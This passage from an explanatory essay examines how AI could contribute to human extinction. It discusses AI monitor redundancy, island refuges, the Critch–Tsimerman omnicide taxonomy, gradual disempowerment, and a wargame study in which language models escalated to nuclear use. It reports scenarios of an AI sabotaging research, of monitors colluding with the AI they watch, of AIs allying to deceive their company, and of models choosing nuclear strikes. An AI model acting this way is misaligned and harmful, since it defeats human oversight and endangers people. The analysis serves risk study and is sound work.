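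Those weeks would help only if people already had protective equipment. Reusable rubber respirators with good filters stop more than 99% of particles, cost tens of dollars and last for years. In early 2020, the American national stockpile held only about 12 million disposable N95 masks for roughly 330 million people. Power and food workers would need protection first, because others would soon run out of necessities if these workers stayed at home. These defences would fail if governments had bought too little equipment or had left testing and warnings to the attacking AI, and they would not protect people against drones.

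### Remote refuges

In a 2020 study, the New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared island countries as possible refuges from an extreme pandemic. They ranked Australia first, followed by New Zealand and Iceland. A refuge would have to keep running without the rest of the world, much as an AI would have to keep running without people. New Zealand grows far more food than it eats, but its only oil refinery closed in 2022, so its tractors and lorries run on imported fuel.

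A refuge would help most against an AI that attacked before it was self-sufficient, because its machines would break down while the islanders could keep farming. In the race ending, however, the AI is self-sufficient, and its drones kill the people in bunkers and the sailors on submarines.

### AI systems on the human side

People might have other AIs to help them against a hostile one. Hugging Face detected the attack on its servers largely with its own AI, and in AI 2027 an older model is the first to find signs that its successor is sabotaging research. Buterin wants individuals to have AI systems that run on their own computers and are loyal to them. Kokotajlo replied that in the race ending of AI 2027, nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone.

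Using several AI monitors helps only if they make different mistakes. If five monitors each independently miss 30% of attacks, all five will miss about one attack in 400 (0.3⁵). But five copies of one model might all miss the same 30%. Models from different companies would probably make more independent mistakes, though they learn from much of the same text. An older model may be easier to trust than a new one, but it is also easier to fool.

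The defence would fail completely if the monitors sided with the AI they were supposed to watch. None of the agents involved in the Hugging Face incident alerted OpenAI. In the race ending, the older AI helps its successor deceive the company, and the Chinese AI cooperates with its American rival although their goals differ.

Such an alliance requires a great deal of trust. The two AIs in the story establish it by jointly designing a successor that is certain to honour their bargain. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible today and will remain so until someone learns how to give a superintelligence exactly the goals they intend. Until then, an AI that proposed an alliance against people would risk being reported by the other AI.

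## Catastrophes caused by people using AI, or intended by no one

An AI that obeyed its owners perfectly could still help kill everyone if they wanted it to. It could also contribute to a disaster that nobody wanted. Axios noted that experts generally worry about two broad paths to catastrophe: people using AI as a weapon and people losing control of it. People could lose control in very different ways, since an AI might seize power or people might slowly give power to it.

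### Who intends the killing

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts possible disasters by who, if anyone, intends to kill. Andrew Critch is an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician in Toronto. They define "omnicide" as an event that kills all or almost all humans, so it need not cause extinction. They exclude falling birth rates because these don't involve killing.

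The first question in their decision tree is whether anyone intended to kill. If nobody did, the omnicide is unintentional. Otherwise, they attribute the intent to a state, an institution such as a company, an individual or small group, or an AI. A disaster that fits several classes goes into the first of them in that order, so a war that a government began and an AI finished would count as the state's. The killers needn't have wanted everyone dead. If a company attacks its enemies and nearly everyone dies, Critch and Tsimerman count all the deaths as intentional, much as a court does when someone tries to murder one person and kills a bystander instead.

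They illustrate each class with a story. In the story of an unintentional catastrophe, robots become better workers than people, gain legal rights, and end up doing most of the earning, buying and voting. Solar panels then bring in more money than crops, so farmland disappears and most of the remaining people starve.

In the story about states, governments guard their borders with fleets of millions of drones, programmed to strike back at once if anyone crosses a line. Each counterattack crosses another line and triggers another strike. Leaders who try to end the fighting look weak, and the machines go on fighting while people die out.

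The institutions are robotics companies that no longer need outside workers and come into armed conflict with their governments. One of them secretly makes a biological weapon, along with a vaccine for its staff. It releases the disease, hoping to trade the vaccine for its safety, but the bargaining fails.

In the fourth story, small groups who want humanity dead practise their plan in detailed simulations of the world until it stops failing, then carry it out.

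None of these four stories clearly ends in extinction. The company's vaccinated staff might live, for example, and the drone war kills "almost all" people. Nearly all the difficulty in the fourth story lies in building the simulator, which would have to predict how billions of people would react to something that had never happened. The other three need robots that can mine, build and repair without human help. Critch and Tsimerman imagine these arriving very soon, with robots making up perhaps 2% of the human-shaped figures in big cities in the late 2020s. In a city of ten million, that would be about 200,000 robots, roughly 15 times the number of humanoid robots manufacturers shipped worldwide in 2025.

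### An economy that no longer needs people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a slower and more careful argument that AI could cause a catastrophe no one intended. They think economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well mainly because none of them could work without people. If machines did the work, that reason would disappear, even if every AI obeyed its owner.

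In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies make coffee and houses because people who earn wages buy them. If AI did the work, the money would go to whoever owned the AI, and companies would have less reason to make what former workers needed.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish losing influence from losing the means to live. The difference depends on two quantities:

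people's income = total output × people's share of it

If output grew a hundredfold while people's share of it fell from 100% to 2%, they would be twice as rich but have little influence over the economy. They could still go hungry if machines outbid them for something scarce like land, which doesn't grow with output. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, many Scottish landlords evicted their tenants because sheep paid better. Most of those families survived, partly because factories and colonies needed workers, which an automated economy might not.

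Governments also depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives citizens leverage. An army may refuse to fire on a crowd, for example. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil, which have less need to listen to their citizens. A government that taxed AI work and used AI police would need its people even less, and could stop a revolution before it began.

Culture depends on people too, because a belief that kills all its believers dies with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read could remove this dependence. A small example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and companies trained later models on data that included these conversations. Even models from other companies then easily took on the same character.

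People might try to use one of these systems to repair another, for instance by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. But they would then rely on a government that no longer needed them. Holding back is also hard, because a company or country that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this handover, and that it could plausibly end in extinction. They give no probability but quote Critch, who in 2024 put the chance of extinction through such a handover at 50%, in addition to other risks from AI. Critch thought the last people would most probably die in the 2040s.

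### Would people let it happen?

Katja Grace has objected that people would still own the machines and receive what they earned. Machines could become the main customers only if the law let them own property, or if companies kept reinvesting their profits and never paid their shareholders. Kulveit and colleagues answer with an example from the researcher Beren Millidge. English aristocrats owned the land when the industrial revolution began, but still lost power to entrepreneurs. This is good evidence that owners can lose influence, but weak evidence that they die, because the aristocrats stayed comfortable.

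Oil states support a similar conclusion. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. Kuwait and Qatar don't need to tax their citizens, and they give them generous benefits but little power over their rulers. But all three countries still rely on human soldiers and officials, so we can't tell from them what a government would do if it didn't need anyone.

People could also ask loyal AI advisers where the trend was leading and vote to change course. Governments have banned profitable practices before, including child labour. But the workers who campaigned for that ban were able to strike, and workers would lose this leverage as machines replaced them. People would therefore have to act early, when there might be little sign of trouble. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, for example, wages rise for years and then collapse before machines can do every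 job.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A war, a shortage of electricity or a strict law could interrupt it and give people time to reconsider. The argument for a loss of influence is fairly strong, but the argument for extinction is much weaker because it depends on people everywhere losing the land and food they live on and regaining none of it.

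### Governments and nuclear weapons

A government that relied on AI in a crisis might cause a much faster disaster. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

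On each turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, to simulate accidents and misunderstood orders. Only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

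At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached the level of threatening an all-out nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side reduced its aggression only 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost every one it played against the other models. In games with a deadline, it always used nuclear weapons and beat the other models 75% of the time. A safety test without a deadline would not have revealed this behaviour.

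All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, and a simulated accident turned it into all-out war. Each nuclear action carried a 5–15% risk of an accident. At 10%, ten such actions would carry a 65% chance of at least one accident (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so leaders who meant only to threaten could easily escalate further than they intended.

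Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that the separate effect of the deadlines is uncertain because they came with particular scenarios. The rules also rewarded aggression. The side that took the more violent action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. One of the leaders had a reputation for bravado and high risk tolerance, and some scenarios warned that the opportunity might not come again. The wars were simulated, so the results are better evidence of how the models play to win than of how often an AI adviser would recommend a real nuclear strike.

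No nuclear power says it wants a machine to decide on a launch. The United States, Britain and France declared in 2022 that humans would keep control, and Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle in 2024. But governments have been reluctant to go further. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a non-binding resolution demanding that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI.

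Of the nine nuclear-armed countries, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. According to Mennesson and Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, the American, British and French governments objected that the text ignored AI's possible benefits for these systems. Russia wanted the nuclear powers to discuss the matter among themselves first. The Arms Control Association (2026) reported that Russia also opposed any binding measures on military AI at talks in Geneva in 2026. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) concludes that governments find it relatively easy to say they won't let AI make launch decisions, but have made no formal commitments to that effect.

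Human control also protects people less if an AI has processed everything the human sees. Mennesson and Harjani warn that operators under pressure may rely too heavily on a machine's advice because it seems more objective than a person's. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov doubted his warning computer partly because it was new, but an officer whose AI had been right for ten years might not doubt its warnings.

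### Individuals and small groups

Hardly anyone has tried to kill everyone. People who plan mass murder usually want something from the survivors, such as land, obedience or attention, or they hate one group in particular. Killing everyone would kill their own families and fellow believers. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo came closer than most to wanting everyone dead. In 1995 its members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. Its leader had prophesied an apocalypse, but the cult expected to survive it.

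Critch and Tsimerman suggest several reasons why someone might want everybody dead: to punish humanity for genocide or environmental harm, to end suffering, to make room for AI, or to feel supremely powerful. They name the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement as an example of people who welcome extinction, though its supporters want people to stop having children and don't propose to kill anyone.

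Even a very rare intention becomes dangerous if enough people can act on it. If *N* people have the means to attack, and each independently has a chance *q* of wanting to, the chance that at least one tries is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

Suppose, as an invented figure, that one person in ten million wants to cause a catastrophe. If a thousand experts have the means, the chance that at least one of them tries is 0.01%. If AI gives the same means to ten million people, the chance is about 63%. In aviation, for example, hundreds of thousands of pilots could crash an airliner on purpose. Almost none ever do, but in 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot flew into a mountainside and killed the other 149 people on board.

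AI might also replace accomplices. A large plot normally needs specialists, any of whom might lose their nerve and go to the police. But unlike a library, a company that runs a model can watch for suspicious requests and cut off the user. This doesn't work for models that people download and run themselves. The best of those are some months behind the leading models, so defenders have a little time to prepare.

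The formula counts attempts, whether or not they succeed. A small group would still have to reach isolated communities, the obstacle that RAND found, with far fewer people and machines than a government has. Its AI might keep hunting people after the group's members had died, but only if it could run and repair its own equipment for years. By then, it would make little practical difference that people had given the original order.

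### What these routes avoid

In a rough judgement for the Australian Human Rights Institute, Toby Walsh ranks unknown methods and the paperclip factory as the least probable scenarios. His objection that intelligence isn't power is much weaker when a government or company uses AI, because a president, for example, already commands an army and doesn't need planning permission. The *Lancet* commission and RAND's team both drew attention to human attackers.

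These critics are probably right that a person is more likely than a rogue AI to cause the next serious disaster, since people already have motives and weapons. But a person is not necessarily more likely to kill everyone, because human attackers nearly always want somebody to survive, if only themselves, and an AI might not.

| Who intends the killing | What the route can do without | What extinction would still require |
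|---|---|---|
| Nobody | an AI that deceives people or seeks power | machines that keep an economy going without people, and nobody holding on to enough land |
| A state | an AI that has to gain power or weapons for itself | a way to kill people in every other country and in its own |
| A company or other institution | an AI with aims of its own | enough force to resist governments, and a way to reach everyone |
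| An individual or small group | an AI with aims of its own | an attack that leaves no isolated survivors |

Therefore, none of these routes depends on what an AI would want. The routes in which people cause the catastrophe deliberately also don't require an AI to be able to win power, because people would give it their own resources and orders. All of the routes still assume that something could kill everyone and that people would fail to stop it.

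Self-sufficiency matters more for gradual disempowerment than for a sudden attack, because an economy that slowly displaced people would have to keep running throughout. If it still needed human miners or electricians, somebody would have a reason to feed them.

With AI at roughly its present level, a war or terrorist attack might kill billions but would probably leave survivors. Gradual disempowerment is the best candidate for extinction without superintelligence. It requires machines that do nearly every job more cheaply than people, and AI of about human ability with good robots might be enough for that. It also involves no sudden attack for people to hide from. But a village that grew its own food could ignore the rest of the economy until somebody took its land, and a single country that reserved farmland for people and could defend it would keep the species alive.
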